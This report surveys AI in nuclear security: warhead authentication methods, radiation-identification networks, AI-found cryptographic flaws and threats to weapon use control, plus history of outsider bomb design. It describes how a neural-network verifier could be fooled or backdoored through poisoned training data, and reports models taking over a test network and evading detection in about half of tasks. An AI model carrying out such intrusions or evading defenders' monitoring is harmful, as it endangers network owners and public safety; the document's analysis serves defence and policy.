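Warhead authentication means measuring an object to check that it is a real nuclear warhead, ideally without revealing its design. It would mainly be used to verify arms-reduction treaties. Without it, a country that had promised to dismantle 500 warheads might hand over 500 dummies and keep the real ones, which could still be stolen or misused.

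In the 1960s, an American programme called Cloudgap tested ways of demonstrating that a weapon had been destroyed. The resulting 1969 report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, found that "many items of classified weapon design information would be revealed" even in the least intrusive version. Later treaties counted missiles and bombers instead of checking that warheads had been destroyed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another party.

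Cryptographers offered a solution in the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without telling them anything else. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*, explain it with a tunnel that forks into two branches, which meet at a door that opens only with a password. Paula wants to prove to Victor that she knows the password without revealing it. She walks down one branch while Victor waits outside. He then comes to the fork and shouts which branch she should come out of.

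If Paula knows the password, she can always obey, going through the door when she has to. If she doesn't, she can obey only when Victor names the branch she is already in, which is half the time. Her chance of bluffing through 16 rounds is 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. If she obeys in all 16, Victor can be almost certain that she knows the password, though he has learned nothing about it.

Physicists at Princeton turned this into a way of comparing warheads, which *ZKPs* (2020) describes in its simplest form. The host country exposes two films with a negative image of a genuine warhead and seals each in a box. The inspectors decide which box goes behind which object, and radiation is then passed through both objects onto the films. A positive image on top of its own negative gives a flat grey, which contains no design information. A host passing off a dummy would need a film that matched the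 dummy and would have to guess where the inspectors would put it, so each round catches a cheat half the time.

This method needs a "golden" warhead for comparison, and Lyu and colleagues object to relying on one because inspectors can't be sure it is genuine. Choosing it at random from a deployed missile removes much of that doubt, since a country is unlikely to keep dummies on its working missiles. Lyu and colleagues also worry that the inspection could reveal secrets about the golden warhead's design, and note that it can only be used to check warheads of the same design. They turned to AI to avoid needing a golden warhead.

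### The Chinese neural network

Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing proposed replacing the golden warhead with a neural network trained to recognise the general pattern of neutron readings from real warheads.

In their arrangement, a neutron source stands on one side of the object. Its neutrons can split uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, but most have too little energy to split the more common uranium-238. The splitting atoms give off faster neutrons, which pass through a thick polyethylene screen with 400 holes, 240 of them plugged with rods. A grid of 1,024 bubble detectors stands behind the screen. These are small tubes in which fast neutrons leave visible bubbles, and they contain no electronics in which someone could hide a bug.

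The screen protects the design because its rods scatter the neutrons, so the bubble counts don't form a clear picture. Without the screen, the counts show a round object, and an inspector who knew enough about the source could work out the structure. The host chooses the pattern of plugged holes and does not tell the inspectors.

The researchers did all of this in computer simulations, using designs they kept secret and a simplified warhead model that other scientists published in 1990. They labelled objects with enough highly enriched uranium as real, and objects with diluted or missing uranium as fake. They then trained the network to distinguish the two using only the counts.

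The researchers report that the system worked, but give no accuracy figure or number of simulated objects. They have so far tested it only in computer simulations, without measuring a real warhead, piece of uranium or bubble tube behind a screen, so The Star's headline, *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), overstates the work. The paper also covers only uranium, while many warheads contain plutonium.

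The fakes were not very hard to detect either. Lyu and colleagues say that diluting or removing uranium clearly reduces the number of neutrons, and the difference is visible by eye in their pictures. Counting all the bubbles might catch the same fakes, but the researchers don't compare the network with that simpler method, so it is hard to tell what the AI contributes.

#### What counts as a warhead

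In the most revealing test, the network classified loose pieces of uranium as a genuine warhead because they matched one in quantity and enrichment. Lyu and colleagues present this as a success, because a network that can't distinguish a warhead from loose uranium can't reveal the warhead's shape.

It also means that the network checks for a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium rather than authenticating a warhead. A host could pass the test by handing over that much uranium and keeping the weapon. Because the host would give up a significant amount of uranium, this might be acceptable under a treaty that aimed to shrink stocks of fissile material, but not under one that counted warheads. The golden-warhead method is narrower, but it tests what inspectors would want to know, which is whether an object is a real warhead.

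#### Whether the screen keeps the secret

The tunnel comes with a proof that Victor learns nothing. Lyu and colleagues support their claim of secrecy less strongly, with pictures of scrambled counts and the test on loose metal. The inspectors would also see the counts, because the procedure has them enter the counts into the network.

In the tunnel, Victor becomes more certain with each round but learns nothing else. With the screen, repetition is risky because each round shows the same warhead through a different random pattern of holes, and the patterns average out. Averaging 100 rounds would reduce the variation caused by the holes to about a tenth of its size in a single round, but leave the warhead's outline unchanged. A patient inspector, working by hand, might recover a blurred version of the picture that the screen was meant to hide. The host could limit the number of rounds or let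 inspectors see only the final verdict, but fewer rounds would weaken the check, and showing only the verdict would again require inspectors to trust a sealed machine.

Training the network also raises a secrecy problem. Both countries are supposed to run the training simulations together, starting from what the host declares about its material. Including the host's real designs would reveal them to the inspectors before the inspection begins, but without them nobody knows how the network will behave on a real one.

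#### Whether either side could trust the network

The host also knows the network, because it helped to train it, and it chooses the pattern of holes. It could try millions of patterns in private, looking for one that makes a fake register as real. An attacker who practises on a stolen copy of a face recogniser has the same advantage. A dishonest host might also add examples to the training data so that one pattern always produced the answer "real". Lyu and colleagues do not test for either trick. Letting the inspectors choose the pattern would prevent both, but they would then know it, and the screen would hide much less.

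### A checking machine with no computer in it

Lyu and colleagues criticise older inspection equipment because it relies on complicated electronics that might contain a back door. Kowitt and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, share that worry but took the opposite approach, building a machine with no AI, software or modern chips. A modern chip has millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to show, so neither side can confirm that it does only what its maker says. Their machine instead uses about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or cut open, and shows its result as a row of lights.

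The machine works by timing neutrons. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, and neutrons of different energies take different times to cross two metres. The machine counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed windows of a few millionths of a second. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons with the energies covered by the first window, while neither form of uranium strongly absorbs those covered by the second. Dividing the first count by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The inspectors never see the rest of the measurement.

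Kowitt and colleagues tested this on real metal. Highly enriched uranium, standing in for a warhead component, gave a ratio of 0.372, and depleted uranium, standing in for a fake, gave 0.482. The gap was about six times the combined uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also put a sheet of uranium strips in the beam to imitate a further precaution, in which the host adds a layer of secret thickness to both the golden object and the one under test. Inspectors can still compare the two ratios but can't work out how much uranium either object contains.

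The test was easy in some ways. The samples were thin and flat, their enrichment levels were at opposite extremes, and none contained plutonium. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the machine on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron generator ran steadily on only two days, and the main result relies on data from those days.

They also suggest a way to deal with distrust. The inspectors supply, say, ten copies of the machine, the host takes eight apart to look for tampering, and the two sides use the remaining two interchangeably. If the inspectors had doctored two of the ten, the chance that exactly those two survived would be 1 in 45. If they had doctored only one and it survived, its results should differ from the other machine's. Nobody can take a neural network apart in this way and recognise each piece as harmless.

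*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports another hardware demonstration of a method of this family. The team built a neutron imager that hides the object's shape behind a specially patterned mask, and showed that it could accept a match and reject a mismatch. The treaty inspection methods that have worked on real objects do not use AI.

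### Recognising nuclear material from its radiation

AI has a stronger record in identifying radioactive material. Many radioactive isotopes give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, which a detector records as a spectrum, a graph with peaks at those energies. An expert or a conventional program can identify the isotope from its peaks, but this is difficult when the source is weak or shielded, when rocks and concrete add their own radiation, or when a cheap detector blurs the peaks together.

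A neural network can learn to analyse the whole spectrum at once, but it needs many examples. Measuring real nuclear material is slow, expensive and often secret, so developers train on simulated spectra. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, measured how much this reduces performance on real spectra. They trained five types of network on about 1.4 million simulated spectra from 32 isotopes, then tested them on real spectra from two types of hand-held detector. Some of the real sources were bare, and others were behind steel, lead or plastic.

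| How the networks were trained | Correct on real spectra |
|---|---|
| Simulated spectra only | 74 to 82% |
| Simulated spectra, then adjusted with unlabelled real ones (best method for each network) | 89 to 94% |
| Labelled real spectra | 100% |

The adjustment in the middle row uses real spectra, although the developers don't know which isotope produced each one. In one version, they train a second network to tell simulated spectra from real ones based on the first network's internal workings, and they train the first network to make this impossible. The first network gradually stops relying on quirks of the simulator and keeps the features that both kinds of spectrum share.

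Adding a few labelled real measurements to simulated training can improve accuracy further. In *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification* (2024), a network trained only on simulations identified 75 per cent of real spectra correctly, and one trained only on 64 real spectra identified 80 per cent. A network trained on simulations and then on the same 64 spectra identified 96 per cent. Agencies that can spend a few days measuring real sources should therefore do so.

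### Why a perfect score can mean very little

Lalor and colleagues attribute the 100 per cent result in the table to easy data. Each spectrum came from a single isotope with a strong signal. They also divided the real spectra at random into training and test sets, so the network was tested on spectra from the same detectors and shielding arrangements it had been trained on.

Simulated tests have this weakness in a more extreme form, because the same simulator usually produces both the training data and the test data. Lalor and colleagues show the effect by using two simulators. They trained networks on simulated spectra of isotope mixtures from one program, tested them on spectra from another, and scored how closely each answer matched the true mixture, with 1 as a perfect match. These networks scored between 0.62 and 0.67, while networks trained on the second program's own spectra scored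 about 0.89. Both tests used only simulated data, so the gap came entirely from differences in detail between the two physics programs.

Shielding adds a further difficulty. In *Material Identification using Multi-Modal Intrinsic Radiation and Radiography*, Nguyen, Wohlberg and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos simulated a well-known plutonium sphere inside one or two layers of other material and tested whether a program could identify the layers. It was right 93 to 99 per cent of the time with one layer and a minute of gamma-ray data, but only 62 to 69 per cent of the time with two layers, which had 196 possible combinations.

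Adding neutron measurements raised the two-layer scores to between 76 and 87 per cent, and extending the measurement to half an hour raised them to at least 96 per cent. Half an hour is practical for a suspicious crate in a locked room, but too long for checking every lorry at a border crossing.

Even these figures come from a simplified problem. The program was given the thickness of each layer and told that plutonium was present, and every layer was perfectly spherical and made of a single material from a set list. The test cases were the training cases with random noise added. Nguyen and colleagues point out that added noise can't represent systematic differences between a simulation and the real world.

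Smugglers can make real cases systematically different from the data used to develop a detection program, because they choose the packaging and can look for something the developers left out. They might also hide one radioactive source behind another that has an innocent explanation. Extra training can help with disguises that developers think of, but no program can analyse gamma rays that never reach the detector. Very heavy shielding tends to show up on an X-ray or a weighbridge, which is a good reason to combine instruments instead of perfecting one.

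High overall accuracy can also hide a critical failure. In a test with equal numbers of samples of 32 isotopes, a program that missed plutonium every time but identified everything else correctly would score 97 per cent. Buyers for nuclear sites should ask for separate results for each isotope.

### AI that adjusts the instrument

A less ambitious use of machine learning, in nuclear inspections, seems the closest to routine work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, measures how enriched a country's uranium is. It is adopting a type of detector whose crystal works as many small regions, some of which give cleaner readings than others. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California uses machine learning to find the regions worth keeping.

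In one case, the software learned to ignore parts of the crystal where a neighbouring peak interfered with the main signal of uranium-235. This cut one source of error to about a third of its previous level. In trials on six real detectors, *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025) reports, the method reduced the uncertainty in enrichment by an average of 20 per cent. The team is working with the manufacturer and the IAEA to put the method on the detectors that inspectors will carry.

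The 20 per cent improvement is modest, but it was obtained with real instruments. The AI only selects the data, and a conventional program that the IAEA already uses calculates the enrichment. If the selection is bad, inspectors can measure a known sample and see that the answer is wrong. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is trying a bolder approach in *Machine learning framework for predicting uranium enrichments from M400*, where a neural network estimates the enrichment itself. That may be more accurate, but it would be harder to check.

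### Where these systems could help

Theft detection is the most promising use of AI against an unauthorised user. A lock that delays a thief is much more useful if the guards know at once that a weapon is missing. Face recognition at the gate, cameras inside and radiation detectors at the exits could shorten the time before guards notice a theft.

The base rate is less of a problem at a weapon store than elsewhere. If 2,000 vehicles a year leave the site and the detector wrongly stops 1 per cent of them, the guards have 20 extra searches, and they may well search every vehicle anyway. At the same error rate, a port that handles a million containers would have 10,000 extra searches. Staff at a weapon store also know what they are looking for, because they can record the radiation of their own weapons in their own containers. These recordings remove most of the gap between simulated and real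 data, though a thief could still add shielding.

Countries can also check their own warheads for substitutions without zero-knowledge methods. Those methods are necessary when the inspector is foreign, but a country does not need to hide a warhead's design from its own cleared staff. Comparing a weapon with an earlier measurement of it would be enough, and it is not obvious that AI would improve much on this.

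Treaty inspection would reduce the danger in a different way, by confirming that weapons due to be eliminated really had been. The main shortage is of agreement between governments, followed by equipment that both sides can take apart. A neural network might eventually help inspectors who have no "golden warhead", a warhead known to be genuine, for comparison. But it would first have to recognise real objects and reject fakes built by people who had studied it, and two rival governments would have to be satisfied that it kept the host's secrets.

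## Whether AI can break the codes and networks behind use control

Attackers can use AI too. In the first week of December 2026, AI companies and government testers announced that new models had found flaws in cryptography that protects the internet, and had taken over a well-defended test network without human help. Neither result involved a nuclear weapon. How much they matter for use control depends on which of its parts resemble that cryptography or that network.

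### Flaws in internet cryptography

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that much of the internet relies on. The flaws are not new, and they lie in the mathematics itself, so correcting a faulty program will not remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

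The companies did not name the weakened algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

American officials had already issued warnings on 2 December that seemed to conflict. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes both statements. In one, issued jointly with two other agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) said that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. In the other, the NSA described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Steve Povolny, a security researcher, told ITPro that the agencies were answering different questions. Good encryption still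 works, but adversaries are recording encrypted messages now, hoping to read them later.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar view. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and "valid" and that it concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. He still thought Britain's timetable was fast enough, with the most important services switching by 2031.

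No company or agency has publicly linked the findings to nuclear weapon codes, though a government that found a link would probably keep it secret. But the NSA addressed its call for a faster switch to the owners of "national security systems". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that this category includes military command and control and weapons equipment, so it should cover at least some nuclear systems.

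Two published sets of results could be confused with the secret one. On 30 November Anthropic described a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack two of the post-quantum standards. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes an IBM cryptographer as saying that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of what the attack needs. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither July result affected systems in use.

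### Why a weapon code is a different problem

The advice to adopt post-quantum standards suggests that the secret findings concern public-key cryptography, which those standards replace. In a public-key system, the owner publishes one number and keeps a related number secret. The system is secure only if nobody can calculate the secret number from the public one in a reasonable time. A mathematical shortcut for that calculation can be disastrous, because attackers already have the public number and can work on it in private for as long as they like.

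A random PAL code has no matching public key from which it could be calculated, so a thief has to guess it. With limited tries, the most capable AI model has no better chance than a person entering digits at random.

AI could help an attacker guess the codes if they were less random than their owners believed, or if some information about them had leaked. If a leak narrowed the possibilities to 1,000, ten guesses would have a 1% chance of including the right code. But the failure would have happened in the office that generated or stored the codes, and a better lock would not have prevented it.

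Modern locks may also use encryption, for example to protect a code on its way to the weapon. The government does not publish the methods, so outsiders can't rule out that one depends on the weakened mathematics.

### The test network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that both OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every completed run, without human help. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

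Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, AISI reported that the best model at the time had completed an easier, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

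Several of the test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest list:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff to notice an attack and respond.
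- One built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports, and thinks a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

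The lack of security staff matters most for nuclear systems, which should have people watching them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, tested the model's ability to avoid detection. It succeeded in 52 per cent of those tasks, almost the same rate as its predecessor, although it had improved at finding and exploiting flaws. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target. A model that defenders catch about half the time may be good enough for a criminal gang that can try a hundred companies, but it is less useful to someone who wants to enter one nuclear network and stay there undetected.

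One supposed limitation of the test may make it more relevant to nuclear systems. AISI notes that few companies still keep their whole network on their own premises, but a secret military network is more likely to be built that way. Its owners would also try to keep it separate from the internet. The most capable models run in large data centres, so an outside attacker would need a connection for the model to work through, or a person or tampered component to carry the attack inside.

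### Which parts of use control are exposed

The answer differs from one part of use control to another. The table gives rough judgements based on public information about each part.

| Part of use control | What an attacker could gain | Exposure to AI-assisted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lock inside the weapon | Ability to arm a weapon already in his hands | Low |
| Software in weapons and their controllers | Ability to change how the equipment behaves | Uncertain |
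| Systems that create, store and distribute codes | Working codes | Moderate |
| Networks that carry orders | Ability to block an order, or perhaps forge one | Moderate, mainly to blocking |
| Design files and suppliers | Knowledge of weaknesses, or a chance to tamper with parts | High |

#### The lock

The models in AISI's test could try something, see what happened, and try again for hours. This isn't possible with a lock that allows limited tries and has no network connection, and experimenting on a weapon that disables itself when tampered with can make it unusable. An attacker also needs physical possession of the weapon, which software can't provide.

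AI could still help a thief who had detailed drawings. John Kane's close knowledge of small switches may have helped him defeat Sandia's first coded switch, and a model might give a thief some of that knowledge. But the model would need accurate information about the particular lock, and the thief would still have to do delicate physical work on the weapon while its owners were looking for it. Stolen design files are therefore a threat even to a lock that never connects to a network.

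#### Software that is hard to replace

Many electronic devices accept new software only if it carries a valid digital signature, a mathematical proof that it came from the right maker. If someone could forge the signature, the device might accept a malicious program as an official update. These signatures usually depend on public-key cryptography.

The NSA gave this problem special attention. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the agency warned that the algorithms behind these checks "may be difficult to update" during a device's lifetime, and that owners might have to replace the hardware. Updating a nuclear stockpile would take much longer than updating a website, because technicians would have to open thousands of warheads, or at least gain access to their equipment.

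The public does not know which American weapons, if any, check software in this way. The electromechanical switches in older locks from the 1960s have no software to replace, so a forged signature is useless against them.

#### Codes in storage and in transit

Somebody has to create the codes, keep records of them and deliver them to the people who may need them. A thief who obtains a working code at any of these steps no longer has to defeat the lock. Computers that hold many codes are therefore more attractive targets than any single weapon, and the models in AISI's test did well at breaking into computers.

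Recording encrypted messages to decrypt later is less useful against codes than against most secrets, because codes can expire. If a unit changes its codes every year and an attacker needs five years to decrypt a recorded message, the code he learns will have expired at least four years earlier. A weapon's design doesn't expire this way, so a recorded file about its lock could remain useful for the decades the weapon stays in service.

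#### Orders

To forge a launch order, an attacker must produce a message that the crew will accept. American submarine crews compare part of the message with codes sealed in a safe on board. A mathematical discovery would not reveal these codes, and neither would imitating a president's voice. An intruder in the communications network would not learn them either, unless he also reached the place where officials keep the matching codes.

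Blocking an order is easier, because the intruder doesn't need any code. He only has to keep the real message from arriving or make the crew doubt it. This would undermine the "always" half of the always/never requirement, and a country that feared such an attack might give commanders more authority in advance.

The American command system has about 200 component systems. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being broken into in a year, independently of the others, an attacker would have an 87 per cent chance of getting into at least one. But few of them could stop an order alone, because an order can reach the forces by several routes.

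#### Files and suppliers

Designers, factories and subcontractors use ordinary computers for much of their work, and some are small companies with small security budgets. Their networks are the most similar to the one in AISI's test, and some may be weaker. Classified design data should be on separate systems, but a supplier's ordinary network can still show who makes a part, when it will be delivered and how the factory tests it. Tampering with a part before delivery could undermine a lock even if nobody could defeat it from outside.

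### What government auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined both the Department of Defense and the NNSA. In October 2018 it reported on years of security tests of American weapon systems still in development. Testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of systems and mostly gone unnoticed. In one case, two people needed an hour to get in and a day to gain full control. GAO did not identify the systems, so the report doesn't show whether any nuclear weapon system had the same faults.

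In March 2021 GAO found that the department had improved its testing and guidance. But some contracts still left out cybersecurity requirements, which made it hard to hold the manufacturers to them.

In September 2022, in the audit closest to use control, GAO found that the NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk. The gaps extended to factory control equipment and to the information technology inside weapons or in contact with them. The seven contractors that run the NNSA's sites were supposed to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three did not believe their contracts required it. The NNSA agreed with GAO's recommendations. In June 2023, GAO reported that the NNSA was still at an early stage of listing the factory and weapon systems at risk.

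These were audits of management. A missing inventory means that the owner may not know what needs protecting, though it doesn't mean that anyone has broken in. In July 2025, hackers did reach some NNSA systems through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. The Department of Energy said very few systems were affected, and no classified information is known to have been lost. The audits are now several years old, and the agencies may have fixed much of what GAO criticised. But GAO's testers in 2018 used simple tools, and an attacker can now get much more capable ones for a few hundred dollars.

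### AI that finds the flaws first

Defenders can use these models too. The owner of a network could run an attack like the one in AISI's test on a copy of it, then repair whatever flaws the model found. The best evidence that AI can also do the repairs comes from a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the finalists' AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted in software, and fixed 43 of them at about $152 per fix. That left 27 flaws unrepaired, and an attacker may need only one. But the results date from August 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

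The owner of a nuclear weapon can also give the model the real drawings and software and a spare lock to test, all of which an attacker would first have to steal. To do this safely, the owner would have to run the model on an isolated, secret system. That system would soon hold a list of the weapon's faults, making it one of the most valuable targets in the country. The fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends could include such work, although the public would probably never see the results.

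Officials seem more divided than cryptographers over the value of finding flaws. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing, and argue that a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the timing is fortunate because governments and companies are already replacing the old methods, so a flaw found now can still influence what they install. His argument fails if AI undermines the replacements as well.

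Security then depends on how quickly owners act. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours. That is realistic for office networks and perhaps for suppliers, which are the most exposed parts of use control. A flaw in a weapon's hardware might remain for years after its owner learned of it.

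American deadlines allow for this slow pace. New commercial equipment for national security systems must support post-quantum methods from 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* requires all Pentagon systems to use those methods by the end of 2031 unless the department grants an exception. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what their models found, intend to finish switching more than four years before that deadline.

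## Bomb design by outsiders before AI

A home-made bomb has no lock, so the question is whether AI makes such a bomb easier to build. It can do so only if a lack of knowledge was holding people back. The evidence from before language models comes from exercises in which outsiders designed a bomb on paper and from the histories of countries that tried to build one. Building a bomb looks easy from the exercises but hard from the histories, mainly because design is only a small part of the work.

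### Three physicists at Livermore

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Analysts called this the "Nth country problem" because nobody knew how many countries would follow the first few. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret experiment to find out how far another country could get toward a bomb without access to secrets.

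*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes an experiment in which a few young physicists had to produce a "credible" design for a nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield, using only unclassified material. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had received doctorates in 1964 in areas of physics far from weapons, and they lacked training in several subjects that a weapon designer needs.

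The laboratory kept them away from colleagues who knew the answers. They had to put their questions to the supervising committee in writing, because the members' facial expressions might have given something away. Other staff ran calculations and experiments for them, using only published techniques, and volunteered no information. James Frank, an experienced weapon designer who edited the reports, compared the staff to a New Englander in a joke. A tourist asks him whether the road goes to Boston, and he says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

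The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Almost half of that went into the final report and other paperwork, leaving little more than one and a half person-years for the design itself. In a State Department memorandum, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton (1967) describes the effort as three physicists working part-time for about three years.

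In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", without building or exploding anything. Livermore's test group told the designers to assume their device had been tested, and gave them results. The committee threw a small party, with a cake that said "Welcome to the Club". Frank later told the designers that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima, according to the National Security Archive. Dobson remembered hearing this only after their last briefing at Livermore, while the 1969 report dates the test results to April 1967. The censored records don't show how much the designers learned on each occasion.

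Livermore's judges were well qualified because they could compare the design with weapons that had worked. But the public can't check their verdict, because censors have removed the design, the test results and the main conclusions. The physicists were also not typical outsiders. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. He placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the laboratory had picked them for their ability to do independent research.

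They also found that a major part of the problem was "to come up with the right questions". This is where an expert tutor could have helped most, but the rules forbade the staff to act as one. A chatbot might now do so, which is a good reason for tests of AI models to measure more than factual recall.

### What the exercise left out

Frank's committee deliberately ignored the production of nuclear material, which it called the first major technical problem, and also excluded engineering and fabrication. An appendix to the 1967 report estimated that a production complex would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff, and identified the material as the major expense. The design took three person-years in total, less labour than such a complex would use in a week.

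The design alone might have taken less than three years. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that the physicists had made a central decision partly because it gave them a more interesting scientific problem. A government might have cared more about quick results. But the team never had to deal with problems in the workshop, which might have taken up most of a real programme's time.

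The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that by 1967 a small, very able team with access to a good laboratory's computers and library could design a plausible bomb on paper from published sources. It does not show that the same team could have built one.

### A student's term paper

John Aristotle Phillips had much less training. In 1976, as a Princeton undergraduate, he used public documents to write a term paper on how to design an atomic bomb. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him no secret information and awarded the paper an A. Newspapers made Phillips famous as the "A-Bomb Kid", and he reported that a Pakistani official had asked him for a copy of the paper.

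The paper showed how quickly a student could collect the main ideas, but not that the bomb would have worked. Nobody built it, and no weapons laboratory is known to have put it through a review like Livermore's. Dyson later recalled that the design was too sketchy for anyone to say whether it would explode, and that he was more worried by how easily Phillips had found the information. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie mentions reports that undergraduates at Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had drafted "roughly feasible" designs, a lower standard than "credible" and a much lower one than a working bomb.

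Governments were already struggling to keep the ideas secret. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed, drew much more attention to the article and in effect officially confirmed some of the author's guesses. A student researcher for a civil liberties group then found a secret weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake.

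### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Even if the ideas were easy to find, countries with thousands of scientists took years to build a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that this is because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, like riding a bicycle. On this view, a state that has the blueprints still has to acquire the skill, either from people who have it or by trial and error.

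They rely partly on how badly the first bomb-makers underestimated the job. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought in 1942 that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. An early plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including secretaries. Within three years it had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

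MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed dozens of weapon designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers insisted that even the best computer programs could not replace judgement, which they had learned from older colleagues and from real tests. Dennis writes in a CIA journal article, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and that the United States never had more than about 50. But these designers worked on advanced weapons, so their experience may be a poor guide to designing a crude one. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a wish to argue against a complete ban on nuclear tests may have influenced what the designers told them.

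### Slow and failed national programmes

The histories of national programmes are the strongest part of the argument. The approximate dates below are MacKenzie's.

| Country | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Known help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Its own scientists had worked at Los Alamos |
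| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Little on weapon design |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but little on weapon design |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |
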